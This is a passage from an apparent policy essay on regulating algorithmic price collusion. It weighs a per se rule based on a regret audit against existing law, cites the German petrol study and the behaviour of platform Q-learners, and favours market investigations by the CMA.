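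An authority could apply the regret audit directly. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* interprets the audit as suggesting a per se rule, under which a practice is illegal without proof of its effects in each case. A firm would have to show that its algorithm competes, whatever its managers intended. But the rule could also punish a small shop that rarely experiments or uses a poor algorithm, and it would require reliable data on costs.

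People who think existing law is sufficient can argue that it already covers the well-documented cases, which involve explicit agreements or shared data. The German petrol study is the best evidence of a wider problem, but it does not show whether the stations' programs learned independently. A broad ban could also remove benefits. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, Q-learners that set both prices and advertising bids coordinated on prices below the competitive level, because lower prices increased total demand on the platform and raised the sellers' profits.

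A rule against reacting to rivals would be even harder to justify, since competition depends on firms responding to a rival's price cut with their own. For independent learners, a market investigation seems a better starting point than a new offence. The CMA could demand the programs' records, test how the programs respond and change the conditions that keep prices high, without having to decide first whether two programs can agree. American authorities have no close equivalent, so they are less able to act when there is no agreement.
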